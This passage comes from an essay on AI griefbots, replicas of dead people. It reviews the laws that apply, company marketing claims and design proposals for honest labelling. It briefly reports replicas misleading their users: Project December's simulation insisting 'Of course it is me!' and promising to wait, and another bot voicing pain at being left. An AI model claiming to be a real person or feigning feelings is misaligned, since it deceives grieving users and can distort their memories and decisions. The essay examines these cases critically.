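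Meta told Munis, "We have no plans to move forward with this example." A patent lets its owner stop others from using an invention but doesn't require the owner to build it. Microsoft filed one in 2017 for chatbots based on a person's messages, posts and voice, and later said it had no plans to develop them either. For now, relatives can have a Facebook or Instagram account removed or "memorialized", which adds the word "Remembering" and stops anyone from logging in.

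### The law in Europe and the United States

The EU's General Data Protection Regulation "does not apply to the personal data of deceased persons", but member states can make their own rules. France, for example, lets people leave instructions about their data, and if they leave none, their heirs can receive digital family mementos. Elsewhere, Alan's wishes may have no force in data-protection law. But the regulation still protects his brother and colleagues, and his messages are full of information about them. It exempts purely personal or household activity, which may cover a daughter who runs a model at home, but it doesn't exempt a company that processes the messages for her.

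Since August 2026, the EU's AI Act has required companies to design conversational systems so that users know they are dealing with AI, unless this is obvious. A single notice can satisfy this duty without showing Alan's daughter which replies quote her father and which the model made up. Anyone who uses AI to make a realistic image, recording or video of an existing person must also disclose that it is artificial, unless the use is private and non-professional. The Act's wording leaves some doubt about whether a dead person counts as "existing". Neither duty gives the family a right to refuse a replica.

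In the United States, the rules on replicas of the dead differ by state:

| State | Whom it protects after death | For how long | What it covers |
|---|---|---|---|
| California | People whose name, voice or likeness had commercial value | 70 years | Realistic replicas of voice or appearance in recordings and audiovisual works |
| New York | Digital replicas of professional performers | 40 years | Realistic replicas in performances such as films and songs |
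| Tennessee | Everyone | 10 years, and longer if commercial use continues | Unauthorised use of name, photograph, voice or likeness |

These laws mainly protect a voice, a face and their commercial value. A program that only produces text, like Joshua Barbeau's simulation of Jessica, probably falls outside the California and New York rules on replicas, however well it imitates someone's manner. It is also unclear whether a private conversation with a cloned voice counts as a "recording" or a "work". A federal bill on unauthorised replicas, the NO FAKES Act, cleared the Senate Judiciary Committee in June 2026, according to ION Analytics.

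Other state laws affect what material a family can use to build a replica. In most states, an executor can get the contents of a dead person's emails and private messages only if that person agreed, for instance in a will or an account setting. If Alan had lived in one of these states and never agreed, his daughter might have only the messages he had sent her.

### China's rules

China has rules that fit griefbots more closely. On 15 July 2026 it brought in measures for services that imitate a human personality, way of thinking and style of communication in order to provide continuing emotional interaction. City-Yuwa's *人工知能擬人化インタラクティブサービス管理暫定弁法* (2026), a Japanese translation of the full text, sets out what providers must do:

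- Tell users that they are dealing with AI, and remind them to watch the time after every two hours of continuous use.
- Let users copy and delete their chat histories, and get separate consent before training a model on sensitive personal information in them.
- Stop when a user asks to leave, without prolonging the conversation to keep them there.
- Act if a user shows clear signs of suicide or self-harm, and contact their guardian or emergency contact.
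- Give notice before ending the service or, if that is impossible, announce the closure promptly.

Providers are also forbidden to offer virtual relatives to minors, so Paren't would be illegal in China, no matter how carefully the mother had planned it. The most serious violations carry fines of up to 200,000 yuan, about $29,000, and regulators can order a service to stop.

No article in the measures mentions the dead or their heirs. The right to copy a chat history lets Alan's daughter keep the replica's messages to her, but it doesn't clearly entitle her to the fine-tuned model that generated them. The measures also set no minimum notice period before a closure, so a provider could comply and still leave her little time to save anything.

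Other rules cover consent. In September 2026 the Supreme People's Court issued guidelines that forbid creating or distributing a recognisable digital replica of another person, including a cloned face or voice, without their consent, according to Xinhua's *China's top court sets rules for AI deepfakes and other disputes* (2026). China's Civil Code separately lets a dead person's spouse, children and parents sue over misuse of their name, likeness, reputation or privacy. The parents of Qiao Renliang, the singer whose fans made an avatar of him, may therefore have a claim. The Code doesn't settle disagreements between relatives, such as when a widow wants a replica and her son objects.

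A further set of rules, on "digital humans", was still a draft when the regulator closed its consultation on 6 May 2026, according to Digital Policy Alert. The draft covers virtual figures that simulate human appearance, according to Xiangxiang Ma's *Analysis of China's Draft Administrative Measures for Digital Virtual Human Information Services* (2026), so a text-only griefbot would fall outside it. Gulf Daily News reports that the draft would require a prominent "digital human" label and ban creating such figures from other people's personal information without consent.

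This could affect Zhang Xinyu, for example. AFP's *Checking risks from AI avatars* (2026) reports that after her father died of cancer, she had an avatar made that looks and sounds like him. If he didn't agree to it while he was alive, he can't now, and a regulator would have to decide whether his daughter could agree for him.

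## Which promises to users and families are honest?

A daughter considering paying for a replica of her father usually has only the company's description to judge it by. Some companies promise little more than to keep his recordings safe, while others promise that she will meet him again.

### What the companies promise

HereAfter AI made one of the more modest promises, but it still couldn't keep it. In *It's time for us to say goodbye*, the notice at the top of its website in July 2026, the company told customers to email if they wanted their recordings. The old sales text below the notice still had a "Try for free" button and a promise that relatives "will always be able to hear your voice" describing the family photographs. On its help page, HereAfter had said more carefully that it "plans to be around for a long time". A company can honestly state a plan that later fails. But HereAfter's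 app-store listing ended with "Your forever", which no start-up can guarantee.

Reflekta (2025) called its service "soul tech" in the press release that launched it. Families supply stories, photographs and recordings, and the company says the avatar "sounds and speaks in the loved one's authentic voice" and reflects the person's "true essence". The release quotes a child of Paul Matusky, a Second World War veteran who died in 2005. The child now starts the day by talking to Matusky's replica and says, "It's been healing."

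Reflekta's co-founder Miles Spencer went further in a podcast interview, Patty's Place's *Saving Family Stories With Reflekta.ai co-creator Miles Spencer*, saying of his late father's replica that "he has a perfect memory". The replica's voice comes from a ten-second voicemail. At first Spencer noticed places where his father would have paused or chuckled, but then he began to wonder how well he remembered the voice after eight years. A mismatch between his memory and the clone is hardly a reason to trust the clone. Spencer also believes that his father's spirit and soul have been there all along and that he now has "a device to connect with it". He is entitled to that belief, but his company cannot show that its software makes such a connection.

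You, Only Virtual (YOV) has made bolder claims over time. Its *Los Angeles AI Company Launches World’s First Posthumous Communications Service* (2021) described its replicas as "virtually as complex and context-sensitive as the individuals they emulate". Fifteen months later, YOV (2023) used the same phrase without "virtually". In 2021, its founder, Justin Harrison, predicted that replicas would become indistinguishable from the people they imitate. In 2026, *AI Chatbots Let People Keep Dead Loved Ones Alive. Should They?* reported him as saying that this was five years away.

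When Michael Bommer became Eternos' first client, the company announced in *Terminally Ill Man Will Leave Behind an AI Powered Talisman* that people could ask his AI version "what he would do in certain situations".

The app 2wai became known for an advertisement, described by The Express Tribune, in which a pregnant woman talks on her phone to an AI version of her late mother. The avatar later reads the baby a bedtime story, talks to him as he grows up, and is finally told that she is about to become a great-grandmother. The advertisement ends with the line "With 2Wai, three minutes can last forever." A real family could do this only if the app lasted for decades. A writer who tried the app for Katie Couric Media's *Swipe To Live Forever* described her avatar as "glitchy".

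An essay from Dakota Digital Academy quotes two of the strongest claims. Artur Sychov, founder of the virtual world Somnium Space, said of its "Live Forever" mode, "You will meet the person." The computer scientist Pratik Desai wrote that, with enough data, relatives had a "100 percent chance" of "living with you forever".

| Claim | What would have to be true | Does the evidence support it? |
|---|---|---|
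| HereAfter AI: "We'll securely save and organize everything" | Someone keeps the files and the family can open them | Yes, while the company lasts or if the family has copies |
| Reflekta: "authentic voice" | The clone has the person's sound, pauses, laughter and changes of tone | Partly, since a short clip can give a recognisable sound |
| Eternos: "what he would do in certain situations" | The replica predicts his choices better than a guess based on people like him | Partly for settled opinions, but poorly for new situations |
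| Spencer of Reflekta: "he has a perfect memory" | The replica remembers events, or at least never gets a record wrong | No, because it looks up records and can invent |
| Matusky's child: "It's been healing" | As a promise to other customers, that they would do better with a replica than without one | Believable for one person, untested for others |
| YOV: "as complex and context-sensitive as the individuals they emulate" | The replica responds to people and events in as many ways as the person did | No |
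| Sychov of Somnium Space: "You will meet the person" | The replica and the person are the same individual | No, on any of the main theories of identity |
| 2wai: "three minutes can last forever" | A few minutes of video are enough to represent someone, and the service never closes | No |

The claim about healing is hard to judge because the customer may be describing their own experience accurately. A company that quotes the customer in a press release, however, suggests that other people will feel the same. MegaNova, which sells an "emotional AI twin", tells visitors that "healing should never be complicated". The philosopher Nora Freya Lindemann, whose work Spitale and Germani discuss, thinks that griefbots should count as experimental therapeutic devices and should be shown to be safe and effective before they are widely used.

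The researchers whom Scientific American interviewed hope for a more limited use, in which patients talk to an AI ghost and then discuss what they felt with a human therapist. Spencer told the podcast's host that "nothing replaces grief" and that Reflekta sometimes cuts off people who use it too much and tells them to go for a walk. For now, a company could honestly say that some users feel better after talking to a replica.

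### "Only your family's data"

Most customers probably don't take "forever" literally. They are more likely to rely on a claim that sounds technical, such as Reflekta's statement that it uses only what the family provides, "never generating responses from outside sources".

This may be true in a narrow sense, if the archive that the program searches contains only the family's material. But the avatar also converses fluently, which no program could learn from one family's letters alone. Spencer himself said that users can upload old photographs and the AI will work out that these are grandpa's brothers, this is the farm and the year was about 1935. Unless somebody wrote the year on the back, the AI must have estimated it from what it had learned elsewhere about clothes, cars or photographic prints. A grandchild who hears the avatar mention 1935 will probably assume that the date came from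 the family.

Eternos has made a similar claim. According to The American Bazaar, Eternos' "Human Life Model" uses only an individual's data "rather than general LLM data" (data from large language models). But on its *About Us* page, Eternos explained that it used other firms' language models to generate the conversations, while its own system provided "the structure and reasoning". Both statements can be true only if the Human Life Model doesn't include the language models that write the sentences.

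The word "remember" on the form for AE Studio's Seance AI overstates what the program does. The form gives users up to 1,500 characters, or about 250 words, to describe how the dead person wrote. Another box asks for the names of other relatives and friends, "So they can remember them." If someone enters Jean as Margaret's sister, the program can mention Jean, but it is only repeating what the user typed.

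Project December describes its service more clearly than Reflekta does. neverabot's *Further Reading* quotes its claim that "we can now simulate a text-based conversation with anyone", including the dead. Customers can tell from "simulate" that the dead person won't be taking part. Reflekta could be as clear by saying that it searches only the family's files for facts about the person, and that a general language model writes the replies and may add things that aren't in those files.

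### Why "digital twin" is a misleading name

In *My AI Mom*, Kushner describes spending six months with his mother and Eternos building what he says the industry calls a "digital twin". Some researchers also use the term, but Annoni, Battisti and Marchegiani (2026) argue in *Personalised LLMs and the risks of the digital twin metaphor* that the term misdescribes all such systems.

The term "digital twin" comes from engineering, where it means a computer model of a physical object that a continuous stream of data keeps up to date. NASA gave it a formal definition for air vehicles in 2010. By this standard, a car's dashboard display is a twin of the car because it changes with sensor readings, but a static three-dimensional model isn't, however exact. A griefbot can't meet the standard because a dead person produces no new data.

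Companies that sell replicas use the word "twin" differently. Because twins are two individuals, Annoni and colleagues take it to mean that the replica strongly resembles the person, not that it is the person. They consider three kinds of likeness.

On a *behavioural* reading, the replica has to give answers that people who know the original would accept as his or hers. Annoni and colleagues test this against the experiment with DigiDan, the model of Daniel Dennett. Researchers asked Dennett ten questions and collected four answers to each from the model. Annoni and colleagues say that experts and readers of a philosophy blog could reliably tell which answers were Dennett's, whereas Karpus and Strasser say the experts found it difficult. Both descriptions could be fair, because an expert could do much better than the 20 percent expected from guessing among five answers and still often choose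 one of the model's answers.

A current model might do better than DigiDan, but Annoni and colleagues also identify problems that a better model wouldn't solve, such as gaps in the records and having to choose which period of a person's life to match.

A *representational* reading is stricter. The replica must have access to the information that made up the person's life, act as one consistent agent at work, at home and among friends, and give its answers for the right reasons. Annoni and colleagues use the example of Derek Parfit, who loved photography. A replica might correctly guess from data about similar people that he enjoyed taking pictures, but on this reading the answer should come from something like his trips to Venice. Most of the opinions of Alan's replica would fail for the same reason. YOV's replicas fail by design, since the company builds each one for a single relationship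 or group.

Companies that sell "digital twins" invite customers to ask the replica about the dead person's life and opinions, so they are using "twin" to mean something closer to a copy. A defender could fairly object that the word itself doesn't promise this much, since identical twins don't have each other's memories and nobody asks a man's twin brother to speak for him after he dies.

On a *phenomenal* reading, the replica would also have to experience the conversation much as the person would have. Annoni and colleagues think that language models are almost certainly not conscious. Other researchers are less sure, but no company has evidence that its replica feels anything, let alone what the person would have felt. Annoni and colleagues call the suggestion that it does "phenomenal deception" and consider this perhaps the most serious harm caused by the name.

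Finding a better name is harder. Voinea and colleagues suggest "AI Simulated Mind", because a twin is a different individual and these systems are meant to simulate one particular person. Annoni and colleagues think this name also promises too much, and discuss "role-playing system" and "linguistic pattern engine" as alternatives. "Role-playing" would probably help a family more, since everyone knows that an actor can play a king convincingly without being one. "Linguistic pattern engine" is accurate, but a widow would learn little from it about what to expect.

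Nobody has tested how these names affect users, but there is some reason to think they could. Annoni and colleagues cite an experiment in which people who read about crime described as a "virus" leaned towards social reform, while those who read about it described as a "predator" preferred tougher enforcement. Researchers could give several groups the same griefbot under different names and ask each group which replies they took to be the dead person's real opinions.

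### Can a replica mislead people who know it is software?

Anthony treats the bot modelled on his cousin as a character, and Amy Kurzweil thinks people should treat chatbots of the dead like plays or poems. Spitale and Germani compare using one to writing letters to the dead, and suggest it may be a conscious ritual as long as the mourner remembers the bot is artificial. If they are right, mourners who remember this are no more deceived than people at a theatre.

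But people at a theatre can pick up false beliefs. Someone who sees *Richard III* knows that the actor isn't the king, yet may go home believing that the real Richard did everything Shakespeare has him do. Similarly, Alan's daughter can know that she is talking to software and still come to believe that her parents nearly bought a cottage in Whitby. She may also find her belief harder to check than the playgoer, who can look Richard up in a history book. Knowing that the speaker is a program therefore doesn't prevent the harm to memory that Ward describes.

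A replica may also contradict what the user knows. When Joshua Barbeau asked the simulation of his fiancée whether it was really her, it replied, "Of course it is me! Who else could it be?", according to Spiegeloog. Barbeau answered that she had died. Nieman Storyboard's *The Simulation of Jessica chapter 3 probes the ethics and power* reproduces the end of their first conversation, when he said he would come back later and it wrote, "I will be here waiting for you," although nothing was waiting for him. Nobody at Project December wrote either sentence, but the site's purpose was to have a program speak as a chosen person, and a loving fiancée might say both.

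Melissa Lunardini, chief clinical officer of the grief-support company Help Texts, worries about "alief deception", in which someone knows the truth but is tricked emotionally. Similarly, people on a glass floor high above a street can know that the glass will hold and still be unable to take a step. Spencer once interviewed his father's replica in front of a couple of hundred people. When it called him "Tiger", his father's private nickname for him, he was so startled that he dropped the microphone, even though he had supplied the nickname himself.

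Being startled like this does little harm, and people seek it out in films. The danger is greater when users act on the feeling. Spitale and Germani mention someone who makes important decisions "because my AI mom said so". Reflekta comes close to recommending this in a press release, where Matusky's child calls the replica "a voice to turn to for advice and understanding", just as the father would have offered. Much of that advice may come from the base model, and the child could follow it out of respect for a man who might have disagreed with it.

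The make-believe defence also assumes that everyone involved has agreed to pretend. Jason Gowin's son was young when his parents introduced Robo-Dad. He now says it will "always be there whenever you want him", but that depends on a small company.

Other people meet a replica they had no part in making. In 2025 the journalist Jim Acosta publicly interviewed a replica of Joaquin Oliver, a student killed in the 2018 Parkland school shooting, which his parents had made for their gun control campaign. Viewers had no way of knowing which of its opinions Joaquin had expressed. In an Arizona court, a judge said he "loved that AI" after seeing a video of Chris Pelkey. Spitale and Germani would rule out uses like this, arguing that the experience of dying might have changed how Pelkey saw the world, and that no recording made before his death could include that change.

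### Designs that would make honest promises possible

A provider would have to label individual sentences to show users which ones come from the person. It can label quotations reliably, because a program can search the archive for the exact words and display them with their date and recipient. Telling a fair paraphrase from an invention is much harder for a program, so a provider would do better to promise only two labels it can apply correctly, such as "quoted" and "not quoted", than to promise four and get some wrong.

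If Alan's daughter asks whether he would have preferred a big city or a small town, the reply could look like this:

| Text on the screen | Label |
|---|---|
| "Leeds is too big for me. I only came for the job." | Alan's words, to his brother, 2016 |
| He might have liked a small town by the sea, where he spent most of his holidays. | Written by AI, with a link to the holiday messages |
| His messages don't mention any plan to move. | Written by AI after a search of the archive |

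The labels should be part of the text, so they remain if she copies the reply and sends it to her uncle. In a spoken conversation, the replica could play Alan's real recordings in his own voice and use a narrator's voice for everything else. HereAfter came close to the first half of this design, since Freethink's *Chatting with my own HereAfter* describes an avatar "geared towards retrieving those recordings". Reflekta does the opposite. It has a cloned voice tell hundreds of stories, so listeners can't hear which words the person actually spoke.

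Spitale and Germani want a stricter rule, under which a replica would be "archivistic rather than generative" and never simulate new memories. Applied strictly, this would exclude most griefbots now on sale. They note that someone might be happy for family to read their diary but not for an AI to use it to write new statements in their name. A provider could therefore ask separately for permission to keep the records and to generate answers from them.

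Alan's reply above is partly in the third person because a program speaking as him can't easily say that his messages don't cover a subject. Some users will still address the program as Alan. If a provider keeps the first person, it can at least forbid the replica to claim that it is really the person, has feelings or waits between conversations.

A replica that admitted every gap would talk much less, since even Park and colleagues' two-hour interviews left more than half of the survey questions open. Customers who hoped for a conversation may not want to hear "I don't know" that often, so companies have a commercial reason to let the model guess. To show how they handle this, they could test each replica on, say, 100 questions that the archive answers and 100 that it doesn't. They would need to publish both results, because a replica could avoid inventing anything by refusing to answer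 every question.

A promise about how long the service will last needs money behind it. Reflekta's plan for one person costs about $149 a year, according to Spencer. Suppose that this is also what it costs to run the replica, and that savings earn 3 percent a year after inflation. The company would then have to set aside:

- for 20 years: 149 × (1 − 1.03⁻²⁰) ÷ 0.03 ≈ $2,200
- for ever: 149 ÷ 0.03 ≈ $5,000

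A customer who pays by the year hasn't bought either. In 2021, YOV announced prices of $499 to set up a replica and $39.99 a month to use it, which would come to about $14,900 over 30 years. Harrison now says users can also talk to a free version, but a company can withdraw a free service at any time. Even a provider that has set money aside may lose access to the base model. It can therefore guarantee the files for longer than the conversations, and an honest contract would give an end date for each guarantee.

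The provider and the user can also agree in advance how the conversations will end. Finalnote, a prototype, limits them to seven days. Its stated purpose is not to bring anyone back, although it also promises an AI presence that "embodies their essence". There is no evidence that seven days is the right length, but if the user has to choose to continue, the conversations won't go on just because the user forgot to cancel a subscription.

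Who sends the last message also matters. When Anthony told his cousin's bot that he was thinking of letting go, it agreed that he had a point, "as much as it pains me to admit". The reply was gentle, but it could make someone feel guilty for hurting a program that had shown no sign of hurt beyond saying so. The company could send the last message in its own name rather than the bot's. An agreed end date would at least spare users a sudden ending, though nobody has tested whether it makes the loss easier.

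### Two promises rewritten

Eternos has promised clients that their "essence lives on in perpetuity", as Annoni and colleagues quote it. A provider with the necessary money and procedures could instead tell the person making the recordings:

> We will keep your recordings until at least 31 December 2046 and give copies to the people you name. If you agree, we will also build an AI program that uses a general language model to answer questions in your style. Before you approve it, you will answer 200 new questions yourself, and we will show you how often the program's answers match yours and which subjects it gets wrong. Your family will see the same results. The program will not be you. After you die, nobody will be able to check whether its answers about something new match what you would have thought. You can choose to leave only the recordings.

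As long as the company never gave the 200 answers to the replica, it could reuse them whenever it changed the base model. It could ask the new version the same questions and tell the family whether the match had improved or worsened, even after the person's death.

For the family, the promise to rewrite is YOV's "you never have to say goodbye". In the 2023 release, Harrison first acknowledged that the loved one "will never be physically present with you again", and then added that this needn't apply digitally. A more honest version might read:

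> You can exchange messages with an AI program that imitates the way your father wrote to you. We can't put you in touch with him. Sentences marked "Dad's words" come from his own messages, and you can see when he wrote them and to whom. The AI wrote everything else. Some of it will be wrong, even when it sounds exactly like him, so we ask you not to treat its advice as his. Some people find these conversations comforting and others upsetting. Nobody yet knows whether they help or harm people in the long run. Your service ends on 30 June 2027 unless you renew it. Either way, you can download his messages and your conversations.

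The second sentence leaves customers free to believe, as Spencer does, that the dead still exist somewhere, without selling them a way to contact them. The full statement would make a poor slogan, and a company that used it would have to compete with others that promise "forever". Spitale and Germani want regulators to set standards for how companies market replicas. If those standards applied to every provider, they would reduce that disadvantage.
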